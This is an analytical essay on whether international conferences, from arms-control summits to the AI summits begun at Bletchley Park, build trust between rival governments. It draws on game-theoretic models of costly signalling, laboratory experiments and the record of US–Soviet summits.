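# International conferences as a means of building trust between countries on new technology: track record and limits

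## What these conferences are and what trust between governments means

An international conference on a new technology is a meeting at which governments, often joined by scientists and companies, discuss how to handle something that none of them can manage alone. Governments have called such meetings about battleships, poison gas, nuclear weapons and, since 2023, artificial intelligence. Most end with a communiqué, a joint text announcing what the participants have agreed. Sceptics will ask what anyone did differently afterwards, and officials sometimes ask this too. According to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the programme for a meeting on AI that May, the hosts planned to ask a few participants how they were fulfilling their commitments from six months earlier at Bletchley Park in England.

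A related question is whether such meetings make rival governments trust one another more. Trust and conduct can change independently. A government may change its conduct because inspectors are watching, while thinking as badly of its rival as before, or it may come to think better of its rival without changing its conduct.

### Trust, inspection and goodwill

Trust here means one government's estimate of how likely another is to return cooperation rather than exploit it. *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*, published by E-International Relations, quotes the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who defines trust as a belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation" and mistrust as a belief that it would rather take advantage. Both are beliefs about motives. If a government keeps a bargain only because it fears punishment, its rival is relying on the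 threat of punishment rather than on that government's willingness to cooperate.

A small calculation shows how much trust a government needs. Suppose it wants only to be safe. If it holds back from building a weapon and its rival does the same, it gains 1. If it holds back alone, it loses 4. If it goes ahead and builds, it ends up at 0 whatever the rival does. Write p for its estimate that the rival will reciprocate. Holding back pays when

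p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 > 0,

which means when p is above 0.8. A government that is only 70% sure of its rival should refuse, even if the rival in fact wants the same deal.

Inspection instead reduces the loss from holding back alone. If inspectors would expose cheating early enough for the government to respond, that loss might shrink from 4 to 1. The government then needs to be only 50% sure, even though its view of the rival's motives has not changed. Governments that think badly of each other can therefore still sign a treaty with thorough inspection, so the treaty on its own is poor evidence of trust. Trust and verification, which Ronald Reagan paired in his maxim "trust but verify", can partly replace each other.

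Escape clauses serve a similar purpose. Stiles, in *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, studied how Europe's microstates have dealt with their partners over the past few centuries and found that most hedge by accepting only arrangements with safeguards, such as the right to opt out. Very small states are unusually exposed, so the finding may not carry over to great powers, but it suggests that a government that signs an agreement does not necessarily have confidence in its partners.

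Some practitioners doubt that trust matters at all. E-International Relations contrasts Kydd with Ehud Barak, the former Israeli prime minister, who argues that every leader will protect his own state's interests at any cost, and that negotiators should therefore look for a deal that benefits both sides. The two positions are closer than they look, because the calculation above includes interests (the gains and losses) as well as a belief. A deal that benefits both governments can still fail if one of them cannot tell whether the other sees it as beneficial.

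Goodwill between individuals is different from trust between governments, though politicians often treat it as all there is to trust. Joe Biden, for example, has said that "personal relationships are the only vehicle by which you build trust." Ku and Mitzen (2022), in *The Dark Matter of World Politics*, describe a field divided on this point. Some scholars, including Kydd, treat the state as if it were a person with beliefs. Others study the people involved, looking at their emotions, their temperament and what happens when two leaders talk face to face. The political scientist Brian Rathbun has raised a problem for the second approach by asking whether a country can trust another country, or only a leader can trust a leader. If only leaders can trust each other, that trust can end when one of them is voted out.

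Both approaches take for granted what Ku and Mitzen call system trust, the everyday confidence that states exist, that they act somewhat like persons, and that a leader's signature binds a country. Because of it, an audience watching two people shake hands also sees two states doing so. Their example is the 1985 Geneva meeting between Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. They argue that if it had been only a meeting of minds, its international effects would have been short-lived at most. This is an interpretation of a single case and hard to test, but it does identify what must happen before personal goodwill affects policy: somebody has to turn it into instructions that officials will carry out and a successor will inherit.

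### Kinds of meeting and kinds of agreement

At a leaders' summit, heads of government meet for a day or a few days. They have the authority to decide but little time to bargain over detail. In a treaty negotiation, diplomats have less authority but can spend months or years working on a text that will bind their states. Once a treaty is in force, its members may hold regular review conferences to examine how well it is working. Many of these follow a consensus rule, under which any participant can block an outcome.

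Expert meetings have the narrower task of settling a technical question that politicians are arguing about, such as whether instruments could detect a secret nuclear test. Governments may appoint the experts. Track-two dialogue is instead between private specialists from rival countries, who have no official authority but often report back to officials at home. The best-known example is the Pugwash conferences, which have brought together scientists from East and West since 1957.

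These meetings produce several kinds of result, and it is easy to take a weaker one for a stronger.

- A declaration is a joint text that states shared views or aims and has no legal force. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, 28 countries and the European Union called for cooperation on the risks of AI.
- A pledge is a promise by a named government or company to do a specific thing, so that others can check whether it did. South Korea's science minister said in May 2024 that the country would open an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, before the end of that year.
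- A confidence-building measure is an agreed practice meant to reduce fear and misreading without limiting weapons. A government might give its neighbours several weeks' notice of a large military exercise, so that they do not mistake it for preparations to invade.
- Verification is the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases to check the number of warheads on missiles.

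The closest comparisons from arms control are the conferences at The Hague (1899) and Washington (1921–22), the Geneva experts' meeting on nuclear tests (1958), the European security talks at Helsinki (1973–75) and Stockholm (1984–86), the Reagan–Gorbachev summits at Geneva (1985) and Reykjavik (1986), the Nuclear Security Summits (2010–16), and the review conferences of the nuclear and biological weapons treaties.

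### The AI summits since 2023

The AI summits are a series of government conferences that Britain began at Bletchley Park. The first focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Later hosts chose broader themes.

| Host and place | Date | Size | Stated theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | About 150 representatives | AI safety, especially of frontier AI |
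| South Korea with the United Kingdom, Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | Leaders' session: 10 countries and the EU; ministers' session: 27 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| France with India, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | More than 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries | Public service AI; future of work; innovation and culture; trust in AI; global governance |
| India, New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | Hundreds of thousands of participants; more than 100 countries | People, Planet and Progress |
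| Switzerland, Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Still to come | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |

The attendance figures for these conferences do not all measure the same thing. For Bletchley, the UK government counted about 150 people from government, industry, universities and civil society, while *France's AI Action Summit*, by the think tank CSIS, describes a cap of 100 people from 30 countries. For Seoul, the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* announced a virtual session for leaders on the first day, and the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the ten countries that took part along with the EU. A larger group of ministers met the next day, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* counts 27 nations in that group.

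The format changed with the Paris summit. CSIS judged that France's decision to "go big" made consensus much harder to reach but suited another French aim, attracting investment in its AI industry. Much of the work took place before the leaders arrived. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* describes contact groups of more than 800 people that met regularly from the summer of 2024.

Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, noted that New Delhi was the first host in the Global South. The attendance figure comes from *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, a 2026 report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, and evidently includes visitors to a public exhibition with more than 300 stands. The larger event did not bring more contact between the leading rivals. One participant told DeepLearning.AI that Chinese participation was "almost nonexistent",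 because the dates overlapped with the Chinese New Year holiday.

Switzerland is the next host, in 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement by the Swiss communications office BAKOM, names the Palexpo exhibition centre as the venue and Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the government's delegate for the summit. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

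In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported. The meeting is not part of the summit series, but it is easy to confuse with the 2027 summit because a Swiss minister announced the summit's dates there.

### Three levels of result

One can judge a conference by the words its participants agreed on, the policies they then adopted, or changes in behaviour. The UK government records that at Bletchley a number of countries and frontier AI companies agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of AI models before release. This was an agreement in words, but Britain also adopted a policy when it launched an AI Safety Institute with staff and a budget. The UK government's *Safety testing chair’s statement of session outcomes, 2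 November 2023* (2023) set the institute's first milestone, which was to have an evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models. Behaviour would change if, say, the institute found a danger in a model and the company delayed the release because of it.

Evidence gets scarcer at each step from declaration to policy to changed behaviour. Declarations are public, and policies can be traced through laws and budgets. A change in behaviour may be visible only to people inside a company or a ministry, and even they may disagree about what caused it. The cause of a policy can also be unclear. Britain announced its institute a week before the Bletchley summit opened, so the summit may have led to the policy or may only have been a convenient occasion to announce it.

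None of these levels measures trust directly. Documents don't record what a government really believes about another's motives, and governments have reasons to overstate or understate their confidence. The strongest evidence of trust would be a government accepting a risk with a rival that it had earlier refused, without gaining any new inspection, escape clause or threat to reduce that risk. Such cases are rare and tend to have more than one plausible explanation.

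### How AI differs from nuclear weapons as a subject for diplomacy

Governments own nuclear weapons and can bargain them away, but private companies build most frontier AI. Company executives therefore attend AI summits, where a government can promise only what it can get its companies to do. A rival has to judge both whether the government means well and whether it can control its companies. A limit on the number of missiles could stay meaningful for a decade or more, although even in the 1970s new missiles carrying several warheads each overtook some of the limits that negotiators had just agreed. AI models can change greatly between summits, and a rule written around the abilities of today's models may miss what matters about their successors. The Swiss organisers have allowed for this with a framework that BAKOM describes as meant to stay open enough for "developments in a rapidly evolving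 field."

Hospitals, banks and software firms use the same general-purpose models that an army or an intelligence service could adapt, so a broad limit would deprive every country of something it wants. Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, but a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can account for. The AI summits have dealt with the overlap by leaving military uses out. The text of the Paris statement in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) opens with a note that, like earlier summits, it "relates to civil applications and use of AI only." This keeps some of the uses that rival governments have most reason to fear off the agenda, even though the models under discussion could be used for them. AI development is also harder to watch. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion, and satellites can photograph missile silos. Satellites can photograph large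 data centres too, but the pictures do not show what the chips are computing, and a finished model is a file that someone can copy. Inspection allowed nuclear rivals to cooperate with little trust. Where inspection is weaker, governments need either more confidence in each other's motives or agreements in which being wrong does them less harm.

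## How a promise or an action changes what a rival believes

A government that means well and one with hostile aims both want their rivals to believe they mean well, and both can say so in the same words. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if a government loses nothing by making it, because a dishonest government can then make it as easily as an honest one. A costly signal is an action that a government with hostile aims would lose too much by taking, so taking it gives rivals some evidence of a government's aims.

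Conferences consist largely of talk, so their ability to build trust depends heavily on whether participants say or sign anything that a hostile government would not. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000), the standard account of how reassurance works, showed that trustworthy players can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

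### Kydd's model of reassurance

Two governments choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In arms control, cooperating might mean scrapping missiles and defecting might mean secretly keeping them. Each government is either benign or hostile, and knows its own type but not the other's. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gives the payoffs as follows.

| Outcome | Payoff to a benign player | Payoff to a hostile player |
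|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | −1 | −1 |

Benign and hostile players lose the same amount when a rival exploits them. They differ only in that a benign player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, while a hostile player has the opposite preference. In a single round, a hostile player always defects because defecting earns it 2 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector.

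What a benign player does depends on its trust, t, here the chance it gives to the other player's being benign too. If it expects a benign rival to cooperate and a hostile one to defect, cooperating is worth 2t − (1 − t), or 3t − 1, and defecting is worth t. Cooperating pays when

3t − 1 ≥ t,

which means when t is at least 1/2. (The threshold in the calculation above was 0.8 because the possible loss there was four times the possible gain.) Two benign governments that each put the other's chance of being benign at 40% will both defect, although both would prefer to cooperate. Political scientists call this kind of tragedy the security dilemma.

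Kydd's solution is to add an earlier round in which the players face the same choice over different stakes. Each player sees what the other did and revises its estimates before the main round. Let a be the size of the first-round stakes relative to the main round, so that a = 0.5 makes each first-round payoff half the one in the table. The first round might involve a few ageing missiles, and the main round might involve the whole missile force.

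If benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile players defect, the first round reveals each player's type. Two benign players then recognise each other and cooperate in the second, main round, while anyone who defected in the first round faces an opponent who defects in the second. This happens only if each type finds it worthwhile to behave this way. For t below 1/2, the payoffs determine when that condition holds.

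Take the hostile player first. Cooperating in the first round costs it a, whatever its rival does, because in either case it gives up one unit of first-round payoff. In return, a benign rival will mistake it for benign and cooperate in the main round, where the hostile player defects and collects 2. The chance of meeting a benign rival is t, so the expected gain from the deception is 2t. The hostile player leaves the trick alone if

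a ≥ 2t.

A benign player that cooperates in the first round gains a if its rival is benign and loses a if its rival is hostile. On average this costs it a(1 − t) − at, or a(1 − 2t). Its reward is mutual cooperation in the main round if the rival is benign, which is again worth 2t on average. It takes the risk if a(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t. Together the two conditions give

2t ≤ a ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t).

| Trust, t | Lowest stakes that deter imitation | Highest stakes a benign player will risk |
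|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | about 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 4 |

At t = 0.2, passing for benign is worth 0.4 to either type. If the first-round stakes are 0.3, a hostile player will give up 0.3 to gain 0.4, and its cooperation looks the same as a benign player's. At stakes of 0.5, a hostile player would lose more by cooperating than it would gain, but a benign player loses only 0.3 on average and still cooperates. At 1, the benign player's average loss rises to 0.6, so it doesn't cooperate either. The formula also agrees with the predictions that Yoder and Haynes list for t = 1/3, where it gives a range from 0.67 to 2. They predict that the types will separate at stakes of 0.8 and 1, that hostile players will sometimes imitate benign ones at 0.6 and below, and that everyone will defect at 2, the upper limit of the range.

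Kydd concluded that benign states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other, because the upper limit stays above the lower one at any t greater than zero. He was answering offensive realists, who hold that governments can hardly ever be confident of each other's intentions and so must assume the worst. They think a gesture large enough to be convincing is too dangerous to make. The disagreement may have lasted because the usable range is narrow when trust is low. At t = 0.1 in the table, it runs from 0.2 to 0.25, and a negotiator would have to choose a step within it without being able to measure either the stakes or the other side's trust.

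The model also has a solution in which every player expects every other to defect in both rounds, so no player gains by behaving differently, at any level of trust. Kydd sets this solution aside as unrealistic because benign players who trusted each other enough would reach the better outcome. A meeting might help them reach it, since even cheap talk can help two governments that already trust each other agree on when and how to act.

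### Signatures, offers and pledges

A government gives up very little by signing a statement of shared aims, so a signature is near a = 0. At t = 0.2, a hostile government would imitate any gesture with stakes below 40% of those in the main bargain, which includes signing. Signing the Bletchley Declaration therefore revealed little about which governments would hold back a dangerous AI model if doing so put them behind a rival. An offer to stop all frontier development without inspection would be much more convincing, but a benign government that distrusted its rivals would not dare to make it. The American offer at Washington in 1921 to scrap battleships already under construction was an attempt at a gesture large enough to persuade rivals but small enough to risk.

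Safeguards change what size of first step works. If inspection halves what a player loses by cooperating in the first round when its rival defects, the same calculation at t = 0.2 gives a range of about 0.67 to 2, up from 0.4 to 0.67. A benign government can then risk a much bigger first move. But a hostile one also loses less by imitating it, so small gestures that used to be convincing no longer are.

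A promise can also carry a cost that comes later. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) starts from a distinction, long familiar in international relations, between sinking costs and tying hands. A government sinks costs when it spends something it cannot recover. It ties its hands when it makes a commitment that carries a cost only if broken. In October 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI. Its examples of tying hands include votes in multilateral bodies and public commitments to test AI models, and it counts licensing and registration requirements for algorithms as sunk costs.

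Under CSET's classification, a conference statement can be a credible signal if voters, a legislature or other governments will punish the government for breaking its word. A promise does not constrain a government if it is too vague for anyone to identify a breach, or if breaches are unlikely to come to light. A government that faces no critical press or opposition at home may find it hard to send this kind of signal, even when it is sincere.

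Some of the more revealing actions take place outside conferences. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her co-authors argue that domestic policies are often more useful than arms reductions for building trust between rivals, because they can reveal a government's intentions without leaving it open to exploitation. For example, Mikhail Gorbachev's release of the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986 did not make the Soviet Union easier to attack. In Kydd's terms, such a step raises the upper limit on what a benign government can risk. It works only if foreign observers have reason to connect it with foreign policy.

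### What people did in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, in 18 sessions at Purdue University, and collected 8,046 observations. In each game a computer paired players at random and assigned each a type. Players knew their own type and the probability that the other was benign, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. First-round stakes were set at one of six values between 0.2 and 2 times those of the main round, where a player could earn up to a dollar. Before the main round, each player saw what the other had done in the first and guessed the other's type, earning 50 cents for a correct guess. Players also stated how confident they were in their guess, which gave Yoder and Haynes a direct measure of trust.

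The stakes affected behaviour in the direction Kydd's model predicts. Hostile players cooperated less as the first-round stakes rose, with the sharpest drop between 0.2 and 0.4. Benign players kept cooperating at about the same rate up to 0.6 and then became more cautious. As a result, the share of cooperative moves that came from benign players rose from under 60% at the lowest stakes to nearly 85% at the highest. Players correctly raised their trust more after a cooperative move when the stakes had been higher. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the main round after a first round with intermediate stakes.

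But benign pairs cooperated far less than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, every benign pair should have cooperated in the main round. With all levels of trust combined, cooperation peaked at just over 40%, at stakes of 0.6. With initial trust at 2/3, it peaked at 54%. With trust at 1/3, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time, even at stakes between 0.4 and 1. Kydd had argued that initial mistrust need not prevent reassurance, but in the laboratory it clearly got in the way. Yoder and Haynes point out that this does not refute his reasoning, because in the model, too, the range of workable stakes shrinks as trust falls.

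Much of the shortfall came from people whose pessimism lowered their own expected earnings. Benign players defected in 43.4% of the situations where cooperating in the first round would have earned them more on average. With high trust and stakes of 0.6, the expected payoff was 65 cents for defecting and 91 cents for cooperating. These defectors also learned less from the other player's moves. After the other player cooperated, their trust rose by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.25 among those who had cooperated themselves, and they guessed the other player's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79%. Repeated play did not change people's strategies. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a disposition only some people have.

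The players were students, and Yoder and Haynes accept that officials might behave more as the model expects. But the students had the advantage of knowing the exact payoffs and the exact odds of facing a hostile opponent, which officials don't know. The students also could not talk to each other, so the experiment tests whether actions reassure people, but not whether a conversation beforehand would have raised the low rates of cooperation. Psychological accounts of personal contact hold that such conversations can increase cooperation.

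Wheeler (2008) raises a different objection, taken from the philosopher Martin Hollis. Hollis argued that trust requires people who will give up profitable chances to exploit others, which someone who cares only about his own payoff can never do. Kydd's benign player avoids this objection by definition, because it gains less from exploiting a cooperator than from cooperating. But the model takes that preference as given. Its governments learn what their rivals are like by dealing with them, but never become more benign as a result.

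### When free talk can carry information

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2026) prove in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* that friendly words fail as reassurance in a model where groups that may be normal or bad meet repeatedly.

Every sender wants the receiver to cooperate, whatever the sender's own intentions. If one message made the receiver more cooperative than another, all senders would choose it, and the receiver would learn nothing from it. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov find that attaching even a tiny burden to messages can restore some information, provided that the burden of sending a conciliatory message is smallest for senders with peaceful intentions and good experience of the other side, and largest for hostile senders.

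An older model by Baliga and Sjöström gives more reason for hope about cheap talk, meaning statements a government can make without giving anything up. In the model, if governments that would arm in any circumstances are very rare, cheap talk can bring the probability of an arms race close to zero. That condition is hard to check, and governments that distrust each other tend to disagree about whether it holds.

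A private threat, by contrast, can change what a rival believes. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) begins with an exchange in 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied in private that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. The reply was only words, and no domestic audience heard it, yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary. Trager argues that even a veiled threat might have pushed Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's chief rival, so Germany would not have risked a bluff if it cared little about Austria.

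In Trager's model, one state either threatens another or keeps quiet. The target then decides whether to give way and whether to prepare for war, after which either state may attack. In his worked example, the target initially thinks there is a 14% chance that the other state would fight over the issue. Making a threat carries a 34% risk that the target will arm itself and attack. Only states that would suffer fairly little from a war accept that risk, so threats come 46% of the time. A threat therefore raises the target's estimate that the other state would fight to 31%, while silence lowers it to zero. The target gives way 66% of the time after a threat and never after silence.

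A threat changes what the target believes only under certain conditions. The target must be able to prepare in ways that hurt the threatening state, or that state would lose nothing by bluffing. If the target is very likely to give way, even states that would never fight will threaten it. If it is very likely to prepare, states that intend to fight will hide their plans and try to catch it off guard. Trager suggests that Israel had this reason not to warn Iraq before bombing the Osirak reactor in 1981. The model also always has a solution in which the target ignores whatever it hears.

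In Trager's account, a threat is informative because it is risky to make, as the rival may respond by arming. Reassurance lacks this risk, since a hostile government benefits if its rival believes the reassurance and lowers its guard. At a conference, a blunt private statement of what a government will not accept may therefore reveal more than a warm speech, but what it reveals may not improve relations. When John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev met in June 1961, each threatened war over Berlin. Trager recounts that Khrushchev afterwards approved most of a KGB plan to tie up American resources around the world, and Kennedy began to take the idea of a nuclear first strike more seriously.

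### Public pledges and private channels

Governments at a conference can reassure each other publicly or privately, and the same assurance can have different effects in each setting. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov compare the two in a model where an older member of one group meets a younger member of another. The older member remembers only whether their last opponent seemed peaceful, and that impression is sometimes wrong. They can give something up to send a private reassurance. Normal players do this only after an alarming experience, and it makes a new conflict between two normal groups less likely. It does not shorten a conflict that has already begun, which ends only when someone mistakes a hostile act for a peaceful one. If that happens 10% of the time, the average conflict lasts ten periods.

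If a message and its result might leak, later players can see whether the last known attempt at reconciliation succeeded. They may all cooperate from then on if it did, or give up if it failed. Both outcomes are possible under the same conditions, so the model cannot predict which will follow. Even where distrust does not become permanent, a public failure can make conflicts last longer.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore favour public pledges when one visible success will lead audiences or institutions to cooperate, or when preventing new conflicts matters more than shortening existing ones. Otherwise they prefer private channels. Their private message still requires some sacrifice from the sender, so the result does not support relying on friendly informal talk. They present no data of their own but cite Katagiri and Min's study of Berlin Crisis documents, which found that elites often gave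 more credence to private statements than to public ones.

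## Meetings between the leaders and officials of rival powers

In Kydd's model, governments learn about a rival only from its actions, but leaders who meet a rival in person tend to think they have learned more. After meeting Vladimir Putin in Slovenia in June 2001, George W. Bush said he had looked him in the eye and got "a sense of his soul". If such impressions are usually right, leaders can tell a sincere assurance from an insincere one with the same wording when they meet, which they can't do by letter, but if the impressions are often wrong, meeting mostly makes leaders more confident in their own judgment.

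### What a leader can learn face to face

In *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2013) and a later book, the political scientist Marcus Holmes made the case for meeting in person. He argues that people cannot fully control what their faces, voices and posture reveal. Observers partly simulate in their own brains the expressions and movements they see, which gives them a sense of the other person's intentions without having to reason them out. On this view, a false assurance is easy to give in a letter, but lying in person takes effort and may show.

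Neuroscientists disagree about how much this kind of simulation contributes to understanding other people. People also seem to be poor at detecting lies. In about 200 studies pooled by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo in 2006, people correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most of those studies used strangers with little at stake, often on video, whereas leaders may talk for hours and meet again. But leaders are also practised performers with a lot to gain from deceiving each other. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain thought he had seen ruthlessness in his face but still believed he would keep his word.

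A rough calculation shows how good a leader's judgement would need to be. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance that his rival is benign, and his impressions are right 54% of the time whichever type he faces. After a favourable impression he should raise his estimate to

(0.2 × 0.54) / (0.2 × 0.54 + 0.8 × 0.46) ≈ 0.23.

His impressions would have to be right 80% of the time to reach 50%, the level at which cooperating becomes worthwhile in Kydd's model. Otherwise he would need nine independent favourable impressions in a row, and first impressions usually influence later ones.

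In *Social Bonding in Diplomacy* (2020), Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler ask why some pairs of leaders bond and others come away disliking each other. They draw on the sociologist Randall Collins, who held that people form bonds when they are physically together, exclude outsiders, attend to the same thing and come to share a mood. Two leaders and their interpreters in a small room can meet those conditions more easily than a hundred delegations reading out statements. This explanation is hard to test because historians usually know which leaders got on before they look for a shared mood, and they can find signs of one in most successful meetings.

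Leaders may also benefit from meeting a rival they neither like nor believe. Holmes and Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *The Psychological Logic of Peace Summits* (2017), stress empathy, which they define as understanding how a conflict looks and feels to the other side, without necessarily agreeing. A negotiator with empathy can better judge which concessions a rival could survive politically at home. Holmes and Yarhi-Milo compared the 1978 Camp David talks, which produced an agreement between Egypt and Israel, with the failed Israeli–Palestinian talks there in 2000.

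The 1978 talks between Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt suggest that leaders can reach an agreement without bonding. According to Druckman and Wallensteen (2017), in *Summit Meetings*, meeting directly strengthened the two men's dislike for each other, and Jimmy Carter had to deal with them separately. Their governments still signed a peace treaty the next year. Each side wanted what the other could give, and Carter could carry offers between them.

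### Vienna, Geneva and Reykjavik

People who argue about summits nearly always bring up Kennedy's meeting with Khrushchev in June 1961 and Reagan's with Gorbachev in November 1985. Druckman and Wallensteen note that writers usually treat the first as a turning point for the worse and the second as one for the better.

At Vienna, Khrushchev gave Kennedy a memorandum demanding a settlement within six months that would end Western occupation rights in Berlin. Kennedy told the journalist James Reston afterwards that Khrushchev had "savaged" him. In July he asked Congress for another $3.25 billion in military spending, and in August East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. The two leaders' only real agreement was to support a neutral government in Laos.

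At Vienna in 1961, Khrushchev meant to force the Western powers out of Berlin if he could do it without a war, and Kennedy meant to stay. Each left with a fairly accurate idea of what the other wanted, and trust fell because what they learned was unwelcome. So even if Holmes is right that people read intentions well in person, it doesn't follow that meetings build trust. On one common account, Khrushchev wrongly concluded that Kennedy would give way under pressure, which encouraged him to put missiles in Cuba the following year. Historians dispute how much this impression mattered, since he also wanted to protect Cuba and make up for the American lead in long-range missiles.

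Reagan and Gorbachev first met at Geneva, where they talked by a fire with only their interpreters present. They signed no arms treaty but agreed on a statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. At Reykjavik in October 1986 they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, then parted angrily because Gorbachev wanted to confine Reagan's missile defence programme to the laboratory. But they had settled many of the terms of a deal on medium-range missiles. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that that deal wait for one on missile defence. That December in Washington they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

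The meetings contributed to the INF Treaty, since much of its content came out of Reykjavik. The foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, met far more often than their leaders and turned what the leaders had agreed into texts. The meetings' effect on trust is harder to establish. Gorbachev made his decisive concession between summits, after Reykjavik had ended badly, and he also had a failing economy and a costly war in Afghanistan to consider. The treaty provided for extensive inspection, so even a fairly suspicious government could have signed it.

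What Reagan said about the Soviet Union, and why, is better evidence of trust. In Moscow in 1988, when a reporter asked whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an evil empire, he replied that he had been talking about another time and another era. Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) found that Reagan relied heavily on his own dealings with Gorbachev to judge Soviet intentions, while American intelligence agencies looked mainly at Soviet military forces. The meetings therefore seem to have changed Reagan's mind, but not the assessments of officials who did not attend. Even in Reagan's case, several other things were changing at the same time. Soviet troops had begun leaving Afghanistan two weeks before he arrived in Moscow, and a government with hostile aims would have found a withdrawal much harder to fake than a friendly conversation.

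### What 103 summits show

Druckman and Wallensteen listed all 103 meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders from Tehran in 1943 to a brief encounter between Barack Obama and Putin in Brisbane in 2014. A meeting counted if it took place face to face at the highest executive level and included a handshake, whether it was a separate event or a chance conversation at a larger gathering. The average was 1.43 meetings a year across all 72 years and 2.51 in the years that had any.

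They then compared these yearly totals with the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's records of armed conflict, which include any conflict over government or territory in which fighting between a state and an opponent kills at least 25 people in a year. For each summit year, they counted the conflicts involving the Soviet Union or Russia, and separately those involving the United States, in the year before, the same year and the year after. The dataset also covers the topics leaders discussed and the number of UN Security Council resolutions. If wars bring leaders together, more conflict should be associated with more summits, and if the leaders then help to manage those wars, there should be some sign of it afterwards.

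Druckman and Wallensteen conclude that conflicts prompted the summits but that the summits did not help manage those conflicts. More frequent summits were also related to international cooperation, but wars involving Russia accounted for that relationship. An analysis that ignored those wars could easily have credited the summits with the cooperation.

Earlier counts pointed in a similar direction. Johan Galtung argued in 1964 that rival leaders meet less when the world is divided into hostile blocs and the outcome of a meeting is hard to predict. He found the fewest meetings in 1948–55, but Druckman and Wallensteen point out that he chose those dates knowing when the blocs had not met. Thompson and Modelski examined 124 summits among five major powers between 1948 and 1971 and found no link between their frequency and military spending or the intensity of conflict. They thought summits at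 least partly reflected changes among the great powers. Agnes Simon studied more than 2,000 summits attended by American presidents and found generally positive effects, but she examined economic relations and presidents' approval ratings, and many of the summits were with allies.

The counts give good reason to doubt that meeting more often reduces fighting. Obama and Dmitry Medvedev met eight times in 2010, the highest total for any year, and four years later Russia annexed Crimea. But the dataset is of little use for judging nuclear or technological agreements. The INF Treaty could have made both countries much safer without ending any war that Uppsala recorded. A crisis that a leader defused before anyone died does not count as a success either. Because the index counts meetings regardless of length, the ten minutes at Brisbane have the same weight as three days at Tehran.

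Druckman and Wallensteen did not measure trust. They chose other variables because there is "no easy way to systematically measure trust from events data". They also raise the possibility that summits have become routine, in which case the number of meetings would reflect the state of relations without affecting it. Since leaders meet more in some kinds of year than in others, comparing years cannot show what would have happened without the meetings.

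### The hotline of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed the American and Soviet governments that they could not talk to each other quickly. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October, which outlined a settlement, took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. Two days later, to save time, he had his acceptance of the final terms read out on Moscow radio.

American and Soviet delegates to a disarmament conference in Geneva signed an agreement on a direct link between their governments on 20 June 1963, and it was working by 30 August. The link used teleprinters rather than telephones. Negotiators preferred text because speech can be misheard and a written message gives the recipient time to translate it and think. The agreement specified a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. It made each government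 responsible for keeping its own end running and for getting messages promptly to its leader.

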